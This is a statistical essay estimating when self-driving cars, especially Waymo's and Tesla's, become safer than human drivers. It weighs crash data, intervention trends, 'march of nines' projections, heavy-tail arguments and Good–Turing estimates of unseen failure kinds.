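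The Argument accepts that the deaths alone prove nothing, but considers the outcome predictable from the large reductions in airbag and serious-injury crashes. This prediction is sensible, but it assumes that the system doesn't have a rare and especially lethal way of crashing, which a count of milder crashes would miss.

Simulations can also provide indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because the test included only crashes that people had, it couldn't show whether the software would have crashes that a human driver wouldn't.

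### The IIHS study

An outside group has repeated part of the comparison. IIHS reports that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024, and had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to police. According to Auto Service World, Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the 1.49 for human drivers.

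These rates imply that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203. The Poisson interval for that reduction is 60% to 76%. For injury crashes, the figures are about 14 against 74 or 75, with an interval of 68% to 90%. As the previous section explained, IIHS used a much lower human benchmark than Waymo and counted fewer of Waymo's crashes. Because the two methods differ so much, their agreement on a reduction of just over 80% in injury crashes is better evidence than either result alone.

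The count depends on the reviewers' judgement about which crashes were reportable. Waymo's driverless cars would match the human rate if they had 203 reportable crashes, which would mean the reviewers had wrongly excluded 139. Police became involved in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged not reportable, or about 92 across all companies. Even if all 92 involved driverless Waymos and were reportable, Waymo would have 156 crashes, still fewer than 203.

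The city results vary more. IIHS found crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and use different human benchmarks, but the gap is large enough that quoting either as the city's safety record without identifying it would be misleading.

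In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Waymo had begun limited operation there only in 2024, and IIHS warns that the sample was relatively small. Suppose Waymo had two crashes where human drivers would have had 1.92. The 95% interval would then stretch from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times it. With a sample that small, a 4% difference in either direction is not evidence that Waymo drove better or worse in Austin. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles there and reported an injury-crash rate 84% below its benchmark, with about 11 crashes compared with the 68 expected at the benchmark rate.

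IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it relies on Waymo for mileage and on the companies that had the crashes for descriptions of them. Without mileage from the other companies, nobody outside them can say whether the 50 reportable crashes that IIHS attributes to Cruise, or the 10 it attributes to Zoox, are many or few for the distance driven.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims don't depend on what drivers tell the police, though they do depend on who was liable. Waymo describes two studies with the reinsurer Swiss Re. The first, peer-reviewed and published in 2024, covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. By the rule of three, zero injury claims over that distance gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.8 per million miles, so the study doesn't show that Waymo has eliminated them.

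The larger study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. Against cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo said all four differences were statistically significant and listed the study as still under peer review.

Waymo's methods for analyzing police-reported crashes have also passed peer review, most recently in a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues that covered 56.7 million miles. That is reassuring about the calculations, but Waymo employees co-wrote these papers. The miles they cover are also included in the 271.3 million the company now reports, so the papers shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations.

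### Objections to the crash data

Zipper's article, as The Argument recounts it, quotes the researcher Henry Liu as saying that the numbers look promising but that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that "We don't have the raw data." The reply is that companies have to report every serious crash to the federal regulator and that anyone can download Waymo's list. Timothy B. Lee, whose publication checks those reports and has occasionally found errors, told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious missing from the crash statistics. He agreed that the comparison would be more credible if it did not come from Waymo. The IIHS study, published six months later, goes some way towards meeting that complaint. (The Argument's writer discloses that his or her wife works for Google, Waymo's sister company.)

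Zipper also drew conclusions about "robotaxis" in general, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. He is right that the industry as a whole has not shown that its cars are safer than human drivers, but The Argument is also right that a city deciding whether to admit Waymo should evaluate Waymo specifically.

A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans changed the benchmark to New York's ride-hail drivers. According to Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter that disputes the report, it puts Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times theirs. The figure is based on three Waymo crashes, one of them from eighteen months earlier, which implies that the ride-hail drivers would have had two over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 times theirs, so the result doesn't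 show that Waymo is more dangerous.

The same three crashes don't settle this comparison in Waymo's favor either. Its claim of a 95% reduction depends on an expected number of crashes in the dozens, while the New York claim depends on an expected number of two. Waymo's crashes also happened in other cities. We won't know how much of Waymo's advantage would remain against professional drivers until someone compares the two in the same places, with the same definition of a serious injury.

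Koopman objects more to what people conclude from the arithmetic than to the arithmetic itself. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that all US cars become autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. The public would rightly refuse to accept this, despite the lower total. He calls such concentrations of harm risk hot spots.

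Waymo's cars appear to be safer for people outside the car as well as for passengers. Waymo reports 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists where they would have had 65. Narrower problems, such as driving past stopped school buses or into floodwater, would not show up in these totals. They matter to whether a city should accept the cars, and they can be early signs of future injuries, but they don't change the date on which the average injury rate fell below the human one.

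### Software updates and new cities

Adding up miles assumes that they all test the same driver. In a mailing-list exchange in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls RAND's paper dated and argues that every change in the surroundings and every software update, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience. Ladkin (2025) replies that neither the questions nor the calculations have aged, and that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions almost 25 years before RAND. The two positions are compatible, because RAND's figures are the distance needed if the system stays the same, and even more driving may be necessary if it changes.

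A long record can also hide a bad software update. Suppose Waymo installed software that doubled its injury-crash rate and drove 10 million miles with it. That would add about 13 or 14 crashes to the 183 already on record. The overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles, and the headline reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

Waymo says that it pools data across software versions because dividing the miles would leave too few crashes for a firm conclusion, and that recent miles make up most of the total. It approves new versions through separate tests before release. These practices are reasonable, but they mean that the public record can confirm a version's safety only after its release.

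Comparing successive data releases gives a rough check on the newest miles. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles to March 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, gives the differences as 707 and 45 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 155 injury crashes, including 3 serious ones. Subtracting these from the June totals leaves about 28 injury crashes and no serious ones in the latest quarter, compared with about 162 and 10 expected for human drivers. Rounding makes the 28 uncertain by about five either way, and missing police reports or changes of method could affect both figures, but the newest quarter still looks no worse than the earlier ones.

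Waymo's record is the best answer to Koopman's point about updates. The company has changed its software many times while the reduction in injury crashes has stayed at 82% in three successive releases. This is evidence that its process for approving versions has worked so far, though it doesn't prove that the next version will be safe. The record justifies less trust in new sensors or an update that replaces the whole system than in a small correction.

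New cities pose the same problem, and even a 100% reduction in crashes can be weak evidence. Waymo's table lists that reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and the Atlanta area. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes, so by the rule of three Waymo's rate is at most 30% of theirs. In Austin they would have had 3.6, which puts the limit at 84%. In Atlanta they would have had 1.9, so Waymo's true rate could still be up to 1.6 times the human one.

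Counting injury crashes of any severity gives a quicker answer, since Waymo has already had about 7 in the Atlanta area, compared with an expected 56. Results from earlier cities with similar roads and weather can also give a forecaster some confidence, but not about driving in snow or on freeways, where Waymo paused its service in May 2026.

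## Projecting a date from measured progress

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a human driver to test whether they are safer than human drivers in the cities where they operate. Tesla's have not, so a forecaster who wants to predict when they will be safer than human drivers has to project the date from how fast they are improving. The forecaster chooses a measure of failure, estimates how fast it is improving, and extends the trend until it reaches the human benchmark.

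Most projections use miles per intervention, because supervising drivers intervene daily and crashes are rare. Some count only critical interventions, which drivers make for safety rather than convenience. To compare the car with human drivers, a forecaster needs to count only the interventions that prevented a crash, because the distance between those is how far the car would go between crashes without supervision.

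If this distance grows by the same factor every year, then

years to crossing = years per tenfold improvement × log₁₀(human miles per crash ÷ system's miles per prevented crash)

EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) puts the human average near one crash per 200,000 miles, including unreported fender-benders. IIHS's human rate for police-reportable crashes gives a similar figure of one per 246,000 miles. Software that would crash every 2,000 miles on its own needs a hundredfold improvement to match the 200,000-mile average. That is two tenfold improvements, so at two years each, the software would reach the human average in four years.

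### The march of nines

In Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", each added nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) cuts failures tenfold and takes about as much work as the last. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving programme from 2017 to 2022, said the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in those five years, with more to go.

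Two nines in five years works out to 2.5 years per nine, and three nines to about 1.7. Karpathy did not say how many nines remained. If the number is between two and five, the work would take between 3.3 years (two nines at about 1.7 years each) and 12.5 years (five at 2.5). Counting from the interview, it would end between early 2029 and spring 2038.

Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many nines remain. At two years per nine, two to five nines would take 4 to 10 years. If a forecaster knew that exactly three remained, uncertainty about the pace would leave a range of only 5 to 7.5 years.

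Counting nines of reliability also requires a unit, such as a mile or a trip, and Karpathy didn't give one. Software that completes 99% of its miles without a failure fails about once every 100 miles, while software that completes 99% of its ten-mile trips without a failure fails about once every 1,000 miles. Electrek's *Two former Tesla self-driving leaders are telling a different story* claims that a driverless car needs 99.9999999% reliability. If that is measured per mile, it would be one failure in a billion miles, about twelve times as far as Americans drive for each road death. Matching human drivers on crashes of every kind takes between five and six nines per mile.

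### From demonstration to product

Karpathy's caution goes back to a ride he took in an early Waymo car around 2014. Electrek's *Tesla's former head of AI warns against believing that self-driving is solved* reports a talk in which he placed the ride in 2013 and described about half an hour on the highways and streets of Palo Alto without an intervention. At the time, he thought self-driving was imminent.

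If the ride covered 15 miles, a car that needed help every 15 miles on average would have had a 37% chance of completing it without help. By the rule of three, the ride couldn't even rule out a car that needed help every five miles. It was good evidence for roughly the first nine of reliability, but Karpathy couldn't tell from one ride whether the car had achieved the others.

He told Patel that this gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure has serious consequences, and that driving demonstrations go back to a Carnegie Mellon truck in 1986. He also denied that the gap had closed by 2025. He said that Waymo had few cars, that they did not yet make money, and that people in remote centres were more involved than passengers might expect, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. He would count self-driving as finished only when it is so widespread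 that people no longer need a driving licence. That would be much later than the crossing date, so some of his remaining nines may come after the crossing.

### Whether each nine costs the same

The assumption that each nine takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and the forecast depends heavily on it. If four nines remain and the next takes two years, all four will take eight years if the rest take equally long. The total rises to just over 16 years if each nine takes 50% longer than the one before, and falls to about five and a half if each takes 25% less time.

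Later nines could well take more work, because engineers have to find failures before they can fix them. Finding ten failures takes 10,000 miles of driving when a fleet fails every 1,000 miles, but a million when it fails every 100,000. Tesla has kept up by driving more. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European regulators, shows that supervised miles on its newer Hardware 4 cars in North America grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. At that rate, mileage grows tenfold every 18 months, slightly faster than Karpathy's pace requires.

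This growth in supervised miles can't last long. Tesla's North American customers drove 9.48 billion supervised miles in the latest twelve months, and Tesla says its US owners drive over 30 billion miles a year manually. If the software drove all of those miles too, the annual total would only grow about fourfold. After that, Tesla would have to sell many more cars or learn more from each mile.

It is hard to tell from a chart of interventions per mile whether progress has slowed. Going from one intervention every 10 miles to one every 100 removes 90 interventions per thousand miles, but going from one every 100 to one every 1,000 removes only nine. The curve therefore flattens even if each tenfold improvement takes the same time, though on a logarithmic scale it would be a straight line. Electrek reports that interventions fell markedly with the last updates under Karpathy and that progress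 has been much less evident since, which could be a real slowdown or just this flattening.

### Tesla's intervention data

Tesla provides little data for projecting a date. It told California that it did not have to report intervention rates because its system is only driver assistance, a position the AI critic Gary Marcus attacked. According to EVXL, Tesla has logged 562 miles of official testing in the state since 2016, while Waymo logged more than 13 million before it received its commercial driverless permit.

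The best-known substitute is a website where owners log their own drives. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* that, in the site's data, highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 within about six months, while city miles rose from 21 to 40. Musk, who had by then missed several of his own predicted dates, called the highway increase "what exponential improvement looks like".

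The highway trend was projected to reach 200,000 miles in spring 2026, and the city trend in summer 2031. The highway figure had gained 0.93 of a nine in six months and had 2.4 nines left to gain, while the city figure had gained 0.28 and had 3.7 left. Both dates assume that every critical intervention prevented a crash. If only one in ten did, the city figure has one fewer nine to gain, and its date moves up to late 2029.

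Hetzner explains that the highway trend was misleading because the older figure included versions from before Tesla replaced hand-written highway rules with a neural network, a change it had already made for city streets. After the switch, highway improvement was much more linear. Musk's exponential trend came partly from a single redesign, and projecting it forward would assume a similar gain every six months. The city figure is more believable, and its pace of about 1.8 years per additional nine of reliability falls within Karpathy's range.

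More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. David Moss, who sells lidar sensors, drove 20,000 miles on version 14.2 of the software without intervening, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, and later reached 25,000. If drivers intervene every 2,000 miles on average, a given 25,000-mile stretch has about one chance in 270,000 of passing without an intervention. But 9.48 billion miles contain 379,000 such stretches, enough to expect one or two by luck. Few owners drive that far in a year, which makes the feat more impressive than this calculation suggests. Moss also had a reason not to intervene, because Tesla's cars display such streaks and reward drivers for extending them. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes his car driving over a huge pothole and past a do-not-enter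 sign.

### Tesla's supervised crash record

The supervised system has far more crash data. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives Tesla's North American figures, updated in October 2026.

| Who is driving | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's software with a supervising driver | 6.0 million | 1.76 million |
| A driver alone, in a Tesla with active safety features | 2.03 million | 685,000 |
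| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 225,000 |

Tesla counts an impact as a collision if it sets off an airbag or another restraint, or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A collision that sets off a restraint is classed as major. Tesla counts crashes regardless of fault, and includes any in which the system was active during the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had taken over. The five-second rule is fair, because without it a crash wouldn't count if the software returned control to the driver at the last moment.

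The US average is a weaker baseline. Tesla calculates it by dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes that led to a tow, which isn't the same as an airbag deployment. It then estimates the figure for minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own fleet. Comparing Teslas with Teslas avoids these problems, but Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for weather, traffic or time of day, and owners choose when to switch the system on. The advantage also narrows on harder roads. In 2025, major collisions were 50% less frequent than with manual driving on busier city streets and 40% less frequent on minor local ones. In Australia and New Zealand, techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km* reports 40% fewer collisions of all sizes.

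These figures all measure the software together with a supervising driver. If drivers prevent 99% of the minor collisions the software would otherwise have, the software alone would have one every 17,600 miles. If they prevent 99.9%, it would have one every 1,760 miles. It would match Tesla's estimate of the US average if drivers prevented about 87%. The software is therefore already good if bored supervisors rarely prevent a collision, but a long way from being safe alone if they do so constantly.

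The trend in Tesla's collision figures doesn't help much in projecting a date either. In November 2025, O'Kane (2025), in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, gave the distance between major collisions as around 5 million miles. If that rose to 6 million in eleven months, each tenfold improvement, or extra nine of reliability, would take more than a decade at the same rate. But the measure also depends on the human driver, who may have become less attentive as the software improved. The share of miles driven off the highway also rose from 36% to 42%, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). This newsletter, a persistent critic of Tesla, argues that miles per collision have recently deteriorated. Tesla's figure is still higher than a year earlier, so any deterioration must be from a peak since then.

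### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025 with employees on board as safety monitors. On 22 January 2026 the company began running cars without them. By July, these cars had driven 380,000 miles with what Tesla called "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Live in the Future calculated that a human driver would have had a 35% chance of the same result. The total reached one million miles in early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and 3.1 million by 18 October.

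On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised miles. Reaching 10 million without them would have required more than twice the daily mileage of late October, which is possible for a growing fleet but should not be assumed.

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* relays Tesla's claim that its robotaxis drove the 3.1 million miles with no injuries and no airbag deployments. According to Tesla, human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes and had 4.1 airbag deployments over the same distance. The injury count includes only crashes in which the robotaxi made first contact, so Tesla left out one in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital.

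The airbag result is better evidence. A fleet that averages 4.1 deployments would have none only 1.7% of the time. However, UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* says the cars mostly drive in limited areas, at low speeds and not on highways. If human drivers on those routes would have had 27% fewer airbag crashes than Tesla assumes, the result would no longer reach 95% confidence.

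By the number of incidents in federal filings, Tesla's robotaxis may be nearly as good as Waymo's, though on easier roads and with looser federal reporting rules than applied to most of Waymo's miles. Motorhead counts 24 driverless Tesla incidents in nearly 2 million miles to the end of September, or about one every 80,000 miles. Electrek had estimated one every 57,000 miles while monitors were still on board, and Fortune (2026) repeated its calculation that this was nearly four times as often as Tesla says people crash. That comparison is uneven, because the incidents included backing into an object at 1 mph, while Tesla's human figure appears to be its estimate for minor collisions, which leaves out such bumps. By the same crude count, Electrek gave Waymo one crash every 98,600 miles, even though Waymo injures far fewer people than human drivers do.

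Remote operators sometimes drive Tesla's robotaxis, but none of Waymo's crash reports describe remote driving. Motorhead found five crashes, three of them since January, in which a remote operator was driving the car. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed by itself. If the definition of driverless allows remote advice but not remote driving, some of Tesla's driverless miles would not count, and Tesla has not said how many.

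### A starting figure for Tesla

A projection for Tesla's software driving without a supervisor on ordinary city streets can start from January 2025's figure of 40 miles per critical intervention. Two years at Karpathy's pace would add 0.8 to 1.2 nines, raising the distance to between 250 and 630 miles by the end of 2026, with a central estimate of about 400.

Waymo's data provide a rough way to convert interventions into crashes. Hetzner cites a 2023 figure of 17,311 miles between interventions for Waymo. Waymo's driverless cars went 98,600 miles per federally reported crash, and about 780,000 per crash that a person would have reported to police. If its test cars drove about as well as the driverless ones, only one intervention in 6 to 45 prevented a crash. At those ratios, Tesla's 400 miles between interventions would mean roughly 2,300 to 18,000 miles per prevented crash.

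A reasonable starting figure is therefore one prevented crash per 5,000 miles, with a range from 500 to 50,000. The range is wider than the arithmetic suggests because the owners' data are old, sparse and self-selected. Some evidence favours the upper half of that range. Tesla's European engineers recorded no safety-critical event in over 230,000 encounters with junctions, crossings and similar features on fixed routes. If a city mile contains five of these, the rule of three implies more than 15,000 miles between such events, at least on routes that the company chose.

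| Miles per prevented crash, end of 2026 | Nines left to reach 200,000 | Years at 1.7 per nine | Years at 2.5 per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The crossing falls between late summer 2029 and the end of 2030 in the central row, and between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2033 across the whole table. Both ranges assume that the trend holds and that 200,000 miles is the right benchmark for these streets.

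### How a trend can mislead

A change in the mix of roads can look like a change in the software. Highways made up 73% of supervised miles on Tesla's Hardware 4 cars in early 2024 and 62% in late 2025. At the tracker's rates of 724 miles per critical intervention on highways and 40 on other roads, that shift alone would cut the combined figure from 130 miles to 96. If a company adds quiet suburbs to its service, its trend steepens even if the driving doesn't improve.

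Supervisors also change, because new users tend to take over early, then learn to trust the car or stop watching. If they come to intervene half as often in the same situations, the software appears to gain 0.3 of a nine, equivalent to six to nine months of progress at Karpathy's pace. Streaks also make progress look greater than it is.

A change in definitions can make a trend meaningless. Tesla's older Autopilot reports gave one crash per 7.08 million miles in the third quarter of 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, and one per 6.36 million a year later, according to Fortune (2026). Tesla's newer series, for Full Self-Driving, gave one per 5 million or so. The two series cover different products and count different crashes, so joining them would show a misleadingly steep decline in miles per crash.

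The hardest failure to detect in advance is a trend that levels off. Suppose software has 100 crashes per million miles, ten of them from causes that no update can fix on the present hardware. The other 90 halve every year, so the total falls to 55 and then 32.5. A forecaster who fits those three points would expect the rate to reach a human benchmark of 5 in a little over three more years, but it never falls below 10 on that hardware. According to dshr (2026), Waymo's Dolgov thinks Tesla has such a limit because cars with only cameras cannot reach Waymo's level of safety. Dolgov has a competing product to defend, and Waymo's level is well beyond what a car needs to be safer than human drivers. Karpathy, who built Tesla's camera system, told Patel that Tesla's approach was more scalable.

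### The case for projecting anyway

All these problems make a projected date uncertain, but ignoring the trend would be worse. Karpathy's recollection of 2017 to 2022 and the owners' city data from 2024 to 2025 come from different periods and measures, yet both imply that each nine takes roughly two years. A trend that has continued through several rewrites of the software deserves more weight than a general sense that driving is hard. Marcus doubted in his essay that either Tesla or Waymo was close to something people could use every day, and Waymo has since proved him wrong in the cities where it operates.

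Progress can also pick up again after levelling off. Tesla's switch to a neural network on highways contributed to an eightfold gain that nobody could have predicted from earlier trends. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* reported in October 2026 that version 15 was imminent. If that version cut failures tenfold at once, the central estimate would move to around the first half of 2028. It could also introduce new kinds of failure that forecasters can't foresee from the old trend.

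A projection can at least be checked. If each tenfold improvement takes two years, 5,000 miles per prevented crash should become about 16,000 by the end of 2027. Tesla could make that check possible by publishing how often remote operators take control of its driverless cars and how many of those interventions prevent a crash.

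## Estimating the problems that have not yet appeared

Projecting Tesla's crossing date from its past pace assumes that the remaining failures will be about as hard to find and fix as those already found. Engineers usually discover a kind of failure only after it has happened to a car, so they find common kinds early and rare kinds late. If a few kinds cause most of the risk, fixing each one removes a large share of it. But driving may have a long tail, meaning many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. In that case, each fix removes very little risk, and the next failure will probably be of a kind nobody has seen.

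### Two worlds that look alike at first

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles, and the other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers in the first world have seen every kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. Engineers in the second have seen about 1% of the kinds, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

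The table follows both worlds on the assumption that engineers fix each kind as soon as it appears and that every repair works.

| Test miles | 100 kinds: surprises so far | 100 kinds: average miles to the next | 100,000 kinds: surprises so far | 100,000 kinds: average miles to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9.5 | 1.1 million | 10 | 1.0 million |
| 100 million | 63 | 2.7 million | 100 | 1.0 million |
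| 1 billion | 100 | 22 billion | 995 | 1.01 million |

After 10 million miles, the expected number of new problems found differs by only half a problem between the two worlds, while chance could easily move either count by three. Two companies with identical test records could therefore be in very different positions. After a billion miles, one would have almost no repairs left to make, while the other would have made 995 repairs and improved by only 1%.

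Real traffic presumably presents both common and rare kinds of problems. Suppose we sort them into bands, each ten times rarer than the one before, and that engineers clear one more band each time their total mileage grows tenfold. If each band carries a tenth of the risk of the one before, ten times the mileage cuts failures tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability. If each band carries half the risk of the one before, ten times the mileage only halves failures, and adding a nine takes about 2,100 times the mileage. A company whose total mileage grows tenfold every 18 months would need 18 months to add a nine in the first case and five years in the second.

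Simulated traffic can show what a tail of rare scenarios looks like. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into scenario classes, 175 of which appeared. Fifteen classes covered three quarters of the segments, and the other 160 covered the rest. When the segments were sorted another way, nearly every possible class had appeared by about segment 59,000, but one was still missing at the end. Most of these scenarios are presumably harmless, and a simulator contains only what its programmers put in, so the results can't show how long the tail is on real roads.

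### Koopman's argument about heavy tails

Koopman calls such a long tail a heavy tail. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary of his position paper, he argues that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure. More driving would still reveal problems, but too slowly for the fixes to lower the overall rate of problems. He concludes that cars will need some way to detect unfamiliar situations and stay safe in them.

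Simulations can also miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 100 million miles of recorded road data, 10 billion miles of simulation based on those recordings, and 10 million miles of road tests. An event that happens once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings, and the simulations will then omit it too unless an engineer thinks of it. If there were 1,000 such kinds of event, about 368 would be missing, and cars in service would encounter one of them about every 270,000 miles. If one in a hundred of those encounters were fatal, there would be a death every 27 million miles, about three times the rate for human drivers.

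Koopman also gives a reason to expect a long tail. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that familiar things can combine into unfamiliar situations. A car should stop at a fixed stop sign and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Fifty ordinary features of a street scene can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, although only some of these would change what a car should do.

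All this makes a heavy tail plausible but doesn't show that driving has one. Koopman's slide of the tail has a question mark in its title, and neither he nor Wagner measures the tail of a real fleet. Koopman is more confident in a later essay, where he writes that companies have found too many edge cases to catch them all, and that catching enough of them is "easily a decade away", if it is possible.

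However, "enough" in that forecast means enough for people to accept the remaining risk, whereas the crossing date depends on whether the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury-crash rate is already far below the human benchmark on the city streets where it operates, with remote assistance available. A system can be safer than human drivers while it still has a long tail of rare problems, provided those problems cause fewer crashes than human error does.

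### The Good–Turing estimate

A forecaster who can't count the unseen kinds can still estimate how often they will turn up. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, whom *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, cites. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

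Suppose a fleet logs 2,000 surprising events in a million miles. Engineers sort them by kind and find 400 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 400 ÷ 2,000, or 20%. Since the fleet has a surprising event every 500 miles and one in five is new, it meets a new kind about every 2,500 miles.

This works because any event in the log, had it come last, would have been new at that point only if the log held no other event of its kind. That is true of 400 of the 2,000 events. If the next event resembles a random pick from the log, it therefore has about a 20% chance of being new. With a log of this size, the random error in that estimate would typically be no more than two or three percentage points.

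*STADS* applies the method to fuzzing, in which testers run a program on many automatically generated inputs. If no input has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper limit on the probability that one remains undiscovered. The limit covers only errors that the testing tool could reach. Similarly, a driving log from Phoenix cannot be used to estimate problems caused by snow.

A machine-learning system may need to encounter a situation more than once to learn from it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations the system has encountered fewer than some minimum number of times. If another 200 kinds of event in the example have happened exactly twice, the chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen at most once is (400 + 2 × 200) ÷ 2,000, or 40%. A team that needs at least two examples of a problem before it can train the software would be unprepared for that 40%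 of events.

One can also calculate how much driving it would take to encounter a kind of scenario of a given rarity. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. By the rule of three, a particular kind that makes up one in 10,000 scenarios has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 scenarios. If there are 1,000 kinds that rare, it takes about 99,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing them all.

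### What the estimate leaves out

The same 20% can mean very different amounts of remaining work. In both columns below, the events not shown are of common kinds, and the software does not change.

| | 400 unseen kinds | 100,000 unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each rare kind happens | once per million miles | once per 250 million miles |
| Kinds seen once in the first million miles | 400 | 400 |
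| Kinds seen twice | 200 | about 1 |
| Chance that the next event is new | 20% | 20% |
| Distance between new kinds now | 2,500 miles | 2,500 miles |
| Distance between new kinds after 10 million miles | 20 million miles | 2,600 miles |

The number of kinds seen twice helps indicate which column a fleet is in. Chao's lower bound, a formula from ecology, estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. It gives 400 for one column and 80,000 for the other. But the larger figure is very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If five kinds, rather than one, had been seen twice, it would fall to 16,000. And because the formula gives only a minimum, researchers can never use a log to rule out further, extremely rare kinds.

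The estimate also leaves out severity, counting an awkward stop the same as a collision with a pedestrian, so a forecaster also needs to know how often new situations cause harm. If a system met a new kind of situation every 2,500 miles and one in 106 of them led to an injury crash, new situations alone would cause one injury crash per 265,000 miles, which is Waymo's human benchmark. If only one in 10,000 did, new situations would barely affect the crossing date.

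The estimate also depends on how finely engineers sort the events in the log. If they separate construction zones by layout, lighting and type of worker instead of putting them all into one category, more kinds of event will have happened only once, and the estimate will be higher. If they treat every event as its own kind, the estimate is always 100%. Estimates from different years can be usefully compared only if the categories stay fixed.

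Repairs also distort the count. If a team fixes each kind of problem after it first appears, each kind will be in its log only once, whether a hundred problems are left or a million. The team can avoid this by rerunning new events in simulation with the old software and recording which ones would have caused trouble.

The method's most important assumption is that future driving will resemble past driving. An estimate based on a million miles in Los Angeles can be good for the next thousand miles there but poor for a first winter in Chicago.

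### Reliability growth models

Software engineers use related tools, called software reliability growth models, to forecast how quickly a program will improve as they repair it. These models extrapolate from the distances between successive failures, using an assumption about how much each hidden fault contributes to the failure rate. The Goel–Okumoto model assumes a finite number of faults that are all equally easy to find, so the failure rate falls exponentially. Bev Littlewood's model allows some faults to cause failures more often than others. Testers tend to find those faults first, so later repairs help less. Choosing between the models therefore requires a judgment about how many of the faults rarely cause failures.

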